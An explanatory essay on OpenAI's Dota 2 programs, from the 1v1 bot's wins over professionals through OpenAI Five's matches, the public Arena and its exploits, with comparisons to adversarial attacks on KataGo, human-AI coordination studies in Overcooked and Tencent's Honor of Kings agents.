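| 10th | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10th | SumaiL, against the version of the 9th | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11th | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

On the night of the Dendi match, OpenAI announced that the program had been "undefeated" against many top professionals that week. Its fuller account five days later included one win against the program by Pajkatt and two by SumaiL.

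Pajkatt won by buying a Magic Wand early. This item gains charges when nearby enemies cast spells, and its owner can turn the charges into health. He lured the program into a fight and then healed himself. The program was usually good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to the list used in training. By Thursday, SumaiL had noticed that the program was casting spells from where he couldn't see it. A wand gains no charge from such spells, a rule OpenAI's engineers hadn't known about.

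OpenAI combined two versions of its bot to play Arteezy. A few hours before he arrived, the newest version kept losing health in the first clash of creeps because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. OpenAI used Monday's version for that opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished joining them twenty minutes before he came.

Dendi's games on the main stage were one-sided. Mineski's *TI7* (2017) described the program's creep block as perfect and its last hits and denies as near-perfect. Kotaku reported that the program had twice as many last hits as Dendi by the third minute and killed him soon afterward. In the second game he died within about two minutes and then gave up.

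### How the 5v5 rules changed

The 23 April 2018 version of OpenAI Five was the first to beat OpenAI's scripted program. The 15 May version won one game and lost one against a team of OpenAI employees at the 46th percentile. By 6 June the system was beating that team, a team of Valve employees and a group of strong players who had never played together. OpenAI expected the system to lose badly to an amateur team at the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team at the 99th, both of which trained together, but it won two of its first three games against each.

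These teams played a much reduced form of Dota 2, which OpenAI enlarged over the following months.

| | June 2018 | 5–9 August 2018 | 22–23 August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same fixed five on both sides | Draft from 18 | 18, in line-ups from a third party | Draft from 17 |
| Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couriers | Five a side, invulnerable | Five a side, invulnerable | One a side, mortal | One a side, mortal |
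| Still excluded | Illusions, summoned units, Scan (a check for enemies in one area) and six items, including Bottle and Divine Rapier | Illusions, summoned units, Scan, Bottle and Divine Rapier | Illusions and summoned units | Illusion Rune and three items that give a player extra units |

Both teams played the same five heroes, so neither could choose a line-up to complement its own strengths, as Inverse complained, and the network had only those five to learn. The bans on wards and invisibility removed much of the contest over information. Without Roshan, the teams could not fight over one of the biggest prizes in a match, an item that quickly revives a dead hero. OpenAI lifted all of these restrictions within weeks, although many commenters had expected this to take another year.

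Normally a wounded hero has to leave the fight to heal. Because five invulnerable couriers constantly delivered healing items, OpenAI Five's heroes could stay near the enemy's towers and keep attacking. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to the courier rule, and many observers felt that they weren't watching real Dota.

The ban on illusions, which are copies of a hero meant to deceive the enemy, probably helped both sides. Merlini, who played against the system that August, said in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that the system never had to guess which hero was real. The players learned that OpenAI had the opposite concern, that a program could control many units perfectly at once. Berner and colleagues attribute the ban to the engineering work needed to let the agent control more than one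 unit.

### From the benchmark to The International

The table lists OpenAI Five's games against professional teams, along with the public benchmark of 5 August 2018, in which four of the five opponents had played professionally.

| Date | Opponent | Score for OpenAI Five | Length of each game (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander | 2–1 | 22, 25, 36 |
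| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | 17, 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Five Chinese stars | 0–1 | 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38, 21 |

At the benchmark, OpenAI Five had 13 kills to the humans' 4 after ten minutes of the first game. But the humans escaped several times by turning invisible, the program put wards in useless places, and one of its heroes stood still when a spell raised a wall across its path. Fogged still thought his team would have only about a 5% chance of winning if the program drafted its own heroes again.

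Four days later Team Secret, then fourth on the professional circuit, lost its first game against the system in 17 minutes and won the next two. Brockman announced the result on 21 August, the day before the system's first match at The International, and added that the system had also lost to several non-professional teams the week before. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) quotes his message.

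PaiN Gaming, a largely Brazilian team among the world's top 18, had already been eliminated from the tournament when it played OpenAI Five. At the start, three of the program's heroes walked in circles. A third of the way through the game, OpenAI Five was winning fights and collecting more gold, but it gradually lost its towers and its base. The next day, it played a Chinese team made up of xiao8, BurNIng, rOtK, Ferrari_430 and SanSheng, according to The Wire. Three of them had once been teammates. OpenAI Five led 9–4 in kills early on but lost.

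### What went wrong in August 2018

Observers agreed that the system fought well but used the map badly. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018), it usually kept level with its opponents on kills but rarely on gold, which is often the better guide to who is winning. Gold also comes from neutral creatures and destroyed buildings, so a team can win its fights and still fall behind. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) described heroes loitering outside Roshan's lair and casting powerful spells with hardly an enemy in range. In the second match they attacked Roshan but lost two towers in the meantime. The article concluded that the system lacked strategic planning.

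OpenAI thought the system needed more training and fewer bugs, and that its last scripted parts should be removed. In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman pointed to stronger opponents, line-ups the program hadn't chosen and the loss of its steady supply of healing. OpenAI had put its chances of winning at 30–40% beforehand.

The new rules can't be the whole explanation, because Team Secret had already beaten OpenAI Five when the system drafted its own heroes and had five couriers. The lengths of the games suggest a more basic weakness. Every game that OpenAI Five won in August 2018 ended within 25 minutes, and every game it lost took at least 35. Berner and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the system relied on large early fights instead of gathering resources and could not recover if the enemy avoided those fights.

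Haste may also have hurt OpenAI's results. The team switched to a single courier on 18 August, four days before the first match. In the last days it also repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network, hoping for a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues list the resulting zigzag in the learning rate among the project's "bloopers". After the first loss, the engineers reduced the rewards for kills and gold so that training would give more weight to winning. The system then played only one more game, which was not enough to tell whether this helped.

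Brockman thought it a mistake to judge the system's prospects from its odd behaviour. He recalled a semi-professional who had beaten the 1v1 program and blamed the program's losses on its strange habits. A week later it began beating him consistently, with the same habits. Results in 5v5 soon supported Brockman's view. In October, OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium twice with the preset line-ups from The International, in games that each lasted at least 48 minutes. The observers had been right about how the system played, but its weakness in long games disappeared within six weeks.

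OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement between The International and the win over OG to eight times as much training compute. The later system beat the earlier one in 99.9% of games, but they played a version of Dota 2 that only the later system had trained on. More training was probably the main cause, but OpenAI also enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters three days after the loss to the Chinese team, and added observations and actions over the winter.

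The OG match was closer than its score. Fortune (2019) called the first game competitive and the second a rout. About five minutes into the first game, OG quickly killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes, and the program's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, advanced down the middle lane and estimated its chance of winning at 95%. OpenAI called the match the first time an AI had beaten esports professionals on a livestream. This omits OpenAI's earlier win over Dendi on the main stage.

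### Was the contest fair?

Both programs read the game through Valve's programming interface instead of a screen. In August 2018, MIT Technology Review reported the complaint that this gave them instant access to more information. The interface hides whatever the fog of war hides from human players, so OpenAI Five had access to nearly the same facts as its opponents. But it received the position, health and items of every visible unit at each step, while human players had to move the view around the map and click on a hero to see what it carried.

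The program may have had a little information that humans lacked in the benchmark and the Team Secret series. Berner and colleagues list the removal of what they call "cheating" observations among the changes for 18 August 2018, after those games, without explaining further. The program did not have this information against paiN, Lithium or OG.

The other complaint concerned reaction time. The 1v1 program reacted in 67 milliseconds, and the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five reacted in 80 milliseconds. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds in July, and the version that beat OG averaged 217. That version received an observation every fourth frame and computed its action while the engine ran the next four, so it responded 5 to 8 frames after an event, depending on when the event happened. Each frame lasted 33 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to a visual signal in a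 laboratory, and Berner and colleagues think they take longer in a real match. The Register noted that a human may pause for a second or two over an important spell.

By 2019, the AI and human players differed little in simple reactions but probably still differed a lot in deciding what to do. Irpan found the AI's play against OG more believable than before, like that of someone with excellent but human mechanics.

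### Precision in the duel and in the team game

OpenAI conceded in June 2018 that its programs' advantages in speed and information "matter most in 1v1". The rules of the duel support this. Shadow Fiend's main attacks strike at fixed distances, so a player has to judge the range exactly. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that the interface gave the program the distance as a number. The players also compete for last hits, where a program has a large advantage if it knows a creep's exact health and reacts in about a quarter of the time a human takes. Dendi said between games that 1v1 is about outplaying the opponent rather than outthinking them.

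Precision alone can't explain the trained program's wins. OpenAI also wrote a scripted 1v1 program for the same interface, which got 70 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane but still lost to reasonable human players. The trained program got about 97, so part of what it learned was precision, but it also learned to bait opponents and to cast spells out of their sight so that their wands gained no charges. In early July it could barely win a game against a semi-professional. A month later it was beating professionals, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its reflexes had changed in between.

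In 5v5, by contrast, the evidence suggests that OpenAI Five did not win through speed or mechanical skill. Blitz, who watched the test matches in mid-2018, judged its last-hitting to be about as good as a median player's, yet it was winning games against a team at the 99th percentile. When OpenAI slowed its reactions from 80 milliseconds to 200, it saw no change in play and concluded that the system's strength lay in teamwork. This was an informal impression, and OpenAI published no win rates to support it. The professional matches are stronger evidence. The version that lost at The International reacted in about 200 milliseconds and the version that beat OG in 217, so the later wins did not come from faster reactions.

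Exact information may be worth more in a team fight than in a duel. Fogged said that human teams stop to ask whether they are stronger before they attack, while OpenAI Five would have the answer instantly. A proper answer requires adding up the health, damage and available spells of as many as ten heroes, which nobody can do in half a second. MoonMeander remembered a courier arriving with a healing item at the last possible moment and a hero using it at once, which he didn't think any human could have done.

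Reflexes probably account for a larger share of the wins in one-versus-one games than in five-versus-five games, while complete and exact data helped in both. To measure either effect, OpenAI would have had to slow the programs further, or make their data less exact, and count how many more games they lost, but it reported no such test.

### Objections to the OG result

The restricted hero pool is the most serious objection. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions?* noted that the match allowed only 17 of the full game's 117 heroes and did not use the standard professional drafting format. Both teams drafted from the same 17, but the restriction put only OG at a disadvantage, because it ruled out most of what OG knew. OpenAI could reply that adding heroes barely slowed early training, but its attempt at 25 heroes fell short of professional level. The match therefore demonstrated mastery of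 a restricted game and left open whether OpenAI Five could master the full one. Irpan also regretted the restriction because strategies learned from 17 heroes may not carry over to the full game, which limits what human players can learn from them.

OG had won The International the previous August but had since declined, and one ranking placed it 11th at the time of the match. Irpan thought this hardly mattered, because the 1v1 program and OpenAI Five had both gone from semi-professional to professional level mostly through more training. That seems right, given how quickly the system overtook teams at paiN's level. Unfortunately, the published list contains no rematch with Team Secret, the opponent that had adapted to the system fastest.

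Two games are also very few. If OG had a chance $p$ of winning each game, it would lose both with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is 25% for evenly matched teams. With the private series, OpenAI Five's record after The International was 12–0. Evenly matched opponents would lose twelve in a row once in 4,096 tries, and the probability stays below 5% as long as

$$(1-p)^{12} < 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.22.$$

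The twelve games therefore suggest that professional teams would have won at most about one game in five. This calculation treats four teams as one and assumes that they didn't improve from game to game. OG may also have been better than the others. Before the match, Brockman told the audience in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that OG was "on another level".

OG's captain, N0tail, disputed the assumption about improvement. Asked after the match about a longer series, he said his team would surely win at least one game out of five, more out of ten, and that over fifty games it would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision. A team with a 22% chance of winning each game would win at least one of five about 71% of the time without learning anything, but it would have to adapt to win reliably after fifty games.

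There is some evidence that professionals could adapt. Team Secret lost quickly and then won twice. SumaiL lost six games to the newest 1v1 program, then won two of three against the previous day's version, which had beaten Arteezy ten times. But SG Esports lost all four of its games, and Alliance lost all three. The program did not learn during a match, so an opponent who found a weakness could have kept using it until OpenAI retrained the network. OpenAI retired the system that month, so nobody played the fifty games, but it let the public play against the system a few days after the match.

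### Five months, or twenty

Twenty months passed between the win over Dendi and the win over OG. This interval is not a reliable measure of how much harder the team game was, because its length depends on which events mark the start and end.

| | 1v1 | 5v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beats scripted opponents | March 2017 | 23 April 2018 |
| First win over human testers | Early June 2017 | By 15 May 2018 |
| First game won against current professionals | 7 August 2017 | 9 August 2018 |
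| First series won against current professionals | 7 August 2017 | 5 October 2018 |
| Beats a world champion | 11 August 2017 (Dendi, champion in an earlier year) | 13 April 2019 (OG, reigning champions) |

In both 1v1 and 5v5, a little over five months passed between the first win over scripted opponents and the first series win against professionals. The win over a champion also came about five months after that first scripted win in 1v1, but nearly twelve months after it in 5v5. The choice of opponent explains part of the difference, since Dendi, the champion beaten in 1v1, was a former champion of the team game and not the strongest 1v1 player that week.

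Much of the twenty months went into work that had little to do with how hard 5v5 is to learn. OpenAI first considered starting from imitation of human play and had collected 5.8 million expert games by August 2017, but the system it announced the following June used none of them. The match dates depended on professional teams' availability and the yearly schedule of The International. After OpenAI's bot beat Dendi, Brockman told people to wait for the next International, according to Synced (2018). By that forecast, the team game took six weeks longer than expected if the private series against Lithium counts, and almost eight months longer if only a public win counts.

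The 5v5 team also shortened the interval by reusing the 1v1 project's randomised training and item scripts and by using far more computing power. OpenAI put the computation used for training at 8 petaflop/s-days for the 1v1 program, 11 for the June 2018 system, 35 for the benchmark system and about 770 for the version that beat OG. The team game would have taken much longer with the computing power used in 2017, and a laboratory that attempted 5v5 first would have had to build everything that OpenAI could reuse.

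Starting from a working 1v1 program, one well-funded group needed at most twenty months to beat the world champions at a restricted team game. The training runs are a better guide to the time spent on learning alone, which was two weeks for the program that beat Dendi and two months for Rerun.

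## Public play, exploits and mixed teams

After The International in 2018, OpenAI Five beat every professional team it played, but it played only four. As Berner and colleagues acknowledge, beating the world champions in one match shows great skill but doesn't show that a program can handle everything people might try. If one team in 500 would find a strategy that beats the program, the chance that every team fails to find one is about 99% for four teams ($0.998^4$), but about 0.2% for 3,193 teams ($0.998^{3193}$), the number that entered OpenAI's public trial in 2019. Professionals are more likely than amateurs to find a weakness, but each of the four teams had only a few games to look for one.

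### The 1v1 program meets the public

SumaiL called the 1v1 program "unbeatable" after losing to it six times in August 2017. OpenAI also set the program up at The International and invited visitors to beat it by any means possible. They played over 1,000 games, and OpenAI sorted the successful methods into three kinds:

- **Creep pulling.** The player walks behind the program's tower and attracts its creeps just as they appear. By repeating this, the player ends up with dozens of creeps following them around the map. The program's tower then has no creeps to protect it and slowly falls, which wins the game.
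- **Speed items.** The player starts with Orb of Venom, which slows an enemy, and Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. The program can't get away in the first minutes and dies once. The player then has to use this lead to get the second kill.
- **Early spells.** The player hits the program with three to five of Shadow Fiend's ranged spells in quick succession at the very start. This takes a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

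The 1v1 rules made these tricks more effective. A player wins by destroying one tower or getting two kills, so a trick only has to work once or twice. In 5v5, a team that loses a tower or two heroes early can still recover. OpenAI thought it could fix the 1v1 weaknesses by adding the tricks to training, as it had done with Pajkatt's Magic Wand. It expected 5v5 to be different, because strange situations are a normal part of that game and nobody could list them all in advance.

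### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. Irpan (2019) had predicted that somebody would find an exploit that worked, and thought the number of players would matter more than their skill.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams. That gives

$$\frac{7{,}215}{7{,}257} \approx 99.4\%.$$

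But people abandoned 3,140 of the games that count as wins, some of them right after a bad draft. Without these games, the win rate is

$$\frac{4{,}075}{4{,}117} \approx 99.0\%.$$

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines 4,075 wins from one count with a 99.4% win rate from the other. The lower rate, which leaves out games that people gave up on, is probably a little unfair to the program, since most of those people were losing. Humans won no more than about one game in a hundred by either count.

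The first human win came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Most of the other winners were also very good. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who shared in at least one win had an average rating of 6,500, and that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. At that rate, the 29 winning teams must have played about 175 games to get their 42 wins, or about six each, while the average team in the Arena played 2.3. Playing more games gives a team more chances to get lucky and more time to learn.

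The wins were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

The ten-win team had found a method, which ONE Esports describes:

- Its players avoided team fights and attacked buildings in whichever lane the program had left open.
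- They killed the program's creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, so this kept their base safe.
- They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to get away after attacking a building.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the program's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly, because the program was slow to come back and defend it.

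ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak. A team that wins each game with probability $p$ wins ten in a row with probability $p^{10}$, which is below 5% unless $p$ is at least 0.74. This is a rough guide, because the streak was the best among thousands of teams. But luck is a poor explanation when almost no other team won twice. The team was probably winning most of its games by then, which supports OG captain N0tail's prediction that his team would win reliably if it could play fifty games.

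The method also resembles how opponents beat OpenAI Five in August 2018, when it could not recover if they avoided early fights. More training had fixed this weakness against professionals who played normally, but not against a team that refused to fight at all. Copies of OpenAI Five often fought in groups, so self-play probably gave it little practice against such opponents.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the program did not learn during the event and that players used Reddit and Discord to share the weaknesses they found. Even so, only 29 teams won. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works on ordinary scripted game bots. That seems right, since the ten-win team's method required five people to coordinate and time their actions well. By contrast, a single visitor in 2017 could beat the 1v1 program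 by running around with its creeps.

The program for the harder, five-versus-five game was apparently more robust than the one-versus-one program. It had trained for ten months instead of two weeks, in far more varied situations, and the longer match gave it time to recover from surprises.

Some of the human wins probably owed more to unfinished engineering than to the difficulty of 5v5. In a Reddit thread where OpenAI's team answered questions that weekend, a player asked why the heroes sometimes placed four wards on the same spot. The team explained that a script bought the wards, and guessed that the network dropped them to make room for better items. The network also couldn't detect where certain spells had landed. One of these, Shrapnel, damages everyone inside an area, and the heroes would walk in, get hurt and walk out again. According to ONE Esports, Brockman called the scripted parts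 "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

People can miss weaknesses that a computer finds. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays far better than any human. Players have used it since 2019 as a practice partner and to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs whose only purpose was to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position they liked but couldn't look at its parameters. Their method differs from self-play in three ways:

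1. The new program, or adversary, plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, it asks KataGo's network how KataGo would reply. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
3. The adversary starts from random play, so it first faces an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one that searches further ahead.

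The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the protected version and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, more than enough for superhuman play. At ten million visits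 per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, become rarer as players get stronger, so Wang and colleagues had reason not to expect one here.

Humans can copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other strong Go programs.

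KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was nine rounds of training in which the attacker and the defender took turns learning to beat each other. The other used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in place of KataGo's type, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods.

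| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift": the defender gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice, to May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, with few stones inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
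| The same | Cyclic, with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that the 65% in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move. The 4% in the table also shows that some attacks stop working when the defender searches further. But the attackers always found an attack that worked, often with much less computation than the defender's training had used.

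Oddly, KataGo can't learn to watch out for a ring of stones, although a child can. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that there are a huge number of ring situations, since the size of the ring and the stones around it can vary. A human sees one idea in all of them, while the network seems to learn them piece by piece. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never need the general idea. KataGo's training moved to transformers in August 2026, according to the project. The 78% in the last row suggests that this change alone won't solve the problem.

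### Has anyone mastered Go?

People usually rank Go below Dota 2 because programs beat the best humans at Go first. That standard measures how well a program does against normal opponents. A stricter standard is exploitability, or how much the best possible opponent could gain against the program. If $v$ is the result the program would get with perfect play on both sides and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the result of its policy $\pi$ against an opponent's policy $\sigma$, the exploitability is

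$$v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then $v$ is 1/2. Against an adversary that wins 97% of its games, KataGo averages 0.03, so its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47. The highest possible value is 0.5.

By this standard, Go was still unmastered years after AlphaGo's victories, and so was OpenAI Five's restricted version of Dota 2. If the ten-win team was winning about three games in four, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.25, even though the team had only a single weekend. It could have been much higher, because nobody trained an adversary against OpenAI Five the way the cyclic adversary was trained against KataGo, for the equivalent of more than six years on one graphics processor. KataGo had survived about three years of public use before Wang and colleagues attacked it, so OpenAI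 Five's 99.4% win rate over four days is weak evidence that it was safe from such an attack.

Researchers can now look for weaknesses using less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an adversary, for game situations in which a program goes wrong. OpenAI had retired its system long before then.

Go should be a relatively easy game in which to build a robust program because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, its rules limit an attacker's moves each turn and programs play it far better than people. Dota 2 is probably harder to play without exploitable weaknesses, since it has hidden information, a hundred more heroes than OpenAI Five ever faced in the Arena, and rules that change. Nobody has tested this comparison, which is based only on the nature of the games, and it doesn't show that Go is easy.

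### Human teammates

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI also showed it playing alongside people. Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, all well-known Dota 2 personalities, and each pair had three teammates controlled by the program. Sheever said that an AI teammate had given its life for her, and added, "I don't get that a lot with [human] teammates." The program had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed that the program would need special training, and was surprised by how well it did without any.

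The Arena also had a cooperative mode. Engadget reports OpenAI's total of 35,466 cooperative games, almost five times the number of competitive ones, and WIN.gg reports 18,689 players. OpenAI's testers enjoyed playing with the program, felt it supported them and thought they had learned from it. But OpenAI's final tally included no measure of how well the mixed teams had played. During the event, an OpenAI researcher wrote in nadipity's thread that the team had not yet fully studied how the program behaved with human teammates.

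Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, doubted that these games showed real cooperation. A superhuman hero helps its team by winning fights and collecting gold, even if it ignores its teammates' plans. Testing for cooperation would require comparing the program with an equally skilled player who ignored the humans.

Carroll and colleagues also explain why training a program with copies of itself works better for beating people than for helping them. If a program expects everyone to play perfectly, an opponent's mistakes can only help it, but a partner's mistakes can ruin its plan. In one of their examples, the program chooses the branch where it expects at least 3 points against an opponent, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the other, it chooses the branch where it and a partner can get 8 points together,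 but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

### Cooking with a stranger

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup. Quick reflexes help little, but the cooks have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. The researchers used five kitchens. In one, neither cook could make a soup alone, and in another, it was best to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

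They recorded about 16 games between humans in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. From one half they trained a network to imitate people, and used it as a practice partner. From the other half they trained a second imitator, which took the place of a human in the tests. They then compared three kinds of program:

- programs that had practised with copies of themselves or with a group of similar programs;
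- programs that had practised with the first imitator;
- the first imitator itself.

Programs trained with programs like themselves scored very well together, but when paired with the stand-in for a human, they struggled to match even the simple imitator. Programs trained with the imitator did much better with the stand-in. The stand-in's mistakes can't explain the whole drop, because a program trained directly with the stand-in scored higher still with it.

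A planning program that calculated nearly perfect moves for both cooks also worked best when paired with itself. It did badly with the stand-in, mostly because its plans relied on its partner moving perfectly.

Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with real people and found a weaker version of the same pattern. The programs that had practised with an imitator did better in most kitchens, and clearly better in some. The imitator predicted these people's actions poorly, but practising with it still helped. The researchers thought the advantage came from learning to adapt to the other cook.

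OpenAI Five's surprising success with human teammates is compatible with this result. In Dota 2, a strong hero can achieve a lot alone, and a misunderstanding usually wastes a few seconds. In a narrow kitchen, two cooks earn nothing if neither steps aside.

### Why four copies are easy teammates

A team of copies never has to agree on how to do things. Suppose a job can be done in two equally good ways, but only if all five teammates choose the same one. Five copies of one network have all learned to choose the same way, so they succeed every time. Five players who learned separately are like the teammates without a shared coin in the number game. If they can't talk or watch each other, they all match only one time in sixteen. Dota 2 is more forgiving, but copies still have an advantage. Carroll and colleagues mention a case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which programs that trained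 together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood.

Copies of a program that share their observations and a source of randomness can act as one player controlling five heroes. OpenAI Five's wins therefore show that reinforcement learning can direct five heroes very well, but they are much weaker evidence that it can work with other players. A human professional has to play with four people who have different habits, and may later change teams.

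OpenAI could have tested, without human players, how much its programs' teamwork depended on having identical teammates. It had two strong programs, OpenAI Five and Rerun, which had learned the game in separate training runs, and each could have controlled some of the heroes on one team. Berner and colleagues report matches between the two programs, but none in which they played on the same team.

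### Learning to work with anyone

Since 2019, researchers have mostly tried to solve the problem by giving programs more varied practice partners. One common method, fictitious co-play, first trains a group of programs separately and then trains a new program to work with all of them. These partners can still fail to cover what people do. Some *Overcooked* kitchens now have tomatoes, but onion soup is quicker to make. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that every partner in the practice group may therefore learn to make onion soup. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the program spoils it. The paper's remedy is to include partners with different preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

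*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) creates variety more directly, by training partners that each play well in their own way but badly with one another. A program that practised with these partners then played with 25 people and scored higher on average than an expert human partner did. The result was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$) and came from a single kitchen layout.

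A program can also adjust to its partner during the game. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer to work out a new partner's habits from what has happened so far. In its human study, each participant played with seven programs in every kitchen and ranked them, identifying them only by hat colour. Hiding the programs' identities was a sensible precaution, because people may judge a teammate more kindly if they know it is famous, and everyone in the Arena knew that theirs was.

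The most recent of these studies varies the kitchens as well as the partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested six methods with 73 people, each of whom played with all six programs in random order. The program that had practised with varied partners and kitchens coordinated better than those using earlier methods. This makes sense because a program that keeps meeting new kitchens can't rely on a routine memorised for one of them and has to learn how to share work in general.

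None of the six methods uses a language model. Language models have an advantage with strangers because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can ask partners what they want to do. But they may be too slow for a game that needs several decisions a second. The *Overcooked* results don't show which matters more. They come from two cooks who can both see the whole kitchen, whereas a Dota 2 player with four unfamiliar teammates also has to guess what five hidden enemies are doing.

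## Comparison with other games and systems

OpenAI never varied the differences between the one-versus-one and five-versus-five games one at a time. Other laboratories' choices of games incidentally allow part of that comparison. Stratego has hidden information but no time pressure, and StarCraft II is played in real time but usually without teammates. If one feature caused most of the difficulty, games with it should have needed more training, or taken AI longer to master, than games without it.

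### Honor of Kings, alone and in teams

Tencent came closest to repeating OpenAI's project, building a 1v1 system and then a 5v5 system for its mobile game *Honor of Kings*. In formal 1v1 matches, both players use the same hero, as in OpenAI's duel, but the match continues until one player's base falls. Tencent's program took about seven minutes to beat a professional under these rules.

Ye and colleagues trained the 1v1 program separately for each hero. They used self-play, a network with a memory, and a shaped reward modelled on OpenAI's. Their main change to the learning method dealt with old data. In PPO, which OpenAI also used, a negative advantage $A$ and a very large probability ratio $w$ make the product $wA$ a huge negative number, and one stale example can then wreck the policy. Tencent therefore put a floor under it. For negative $A$, the quantity to maximise became

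$$\max\{\,\min\{wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\},\ 3A\,\}.$$

With $A = -1$ and $w = 50$, ordinary PPO gives −50 and Tencent's version gives −3.

The programmers also blocked choices a player would know are useless, such as walking into a wall or casting a spell that isn't ready. Adding this "action mask" to a basic version of the program cut training time from 80 hours to 65 and left its strength about the same. After six hours of training, the full program beat the game's built-in opponent every time. It reached the top 1% of players after about 30 hours and matched professionals after about 70.

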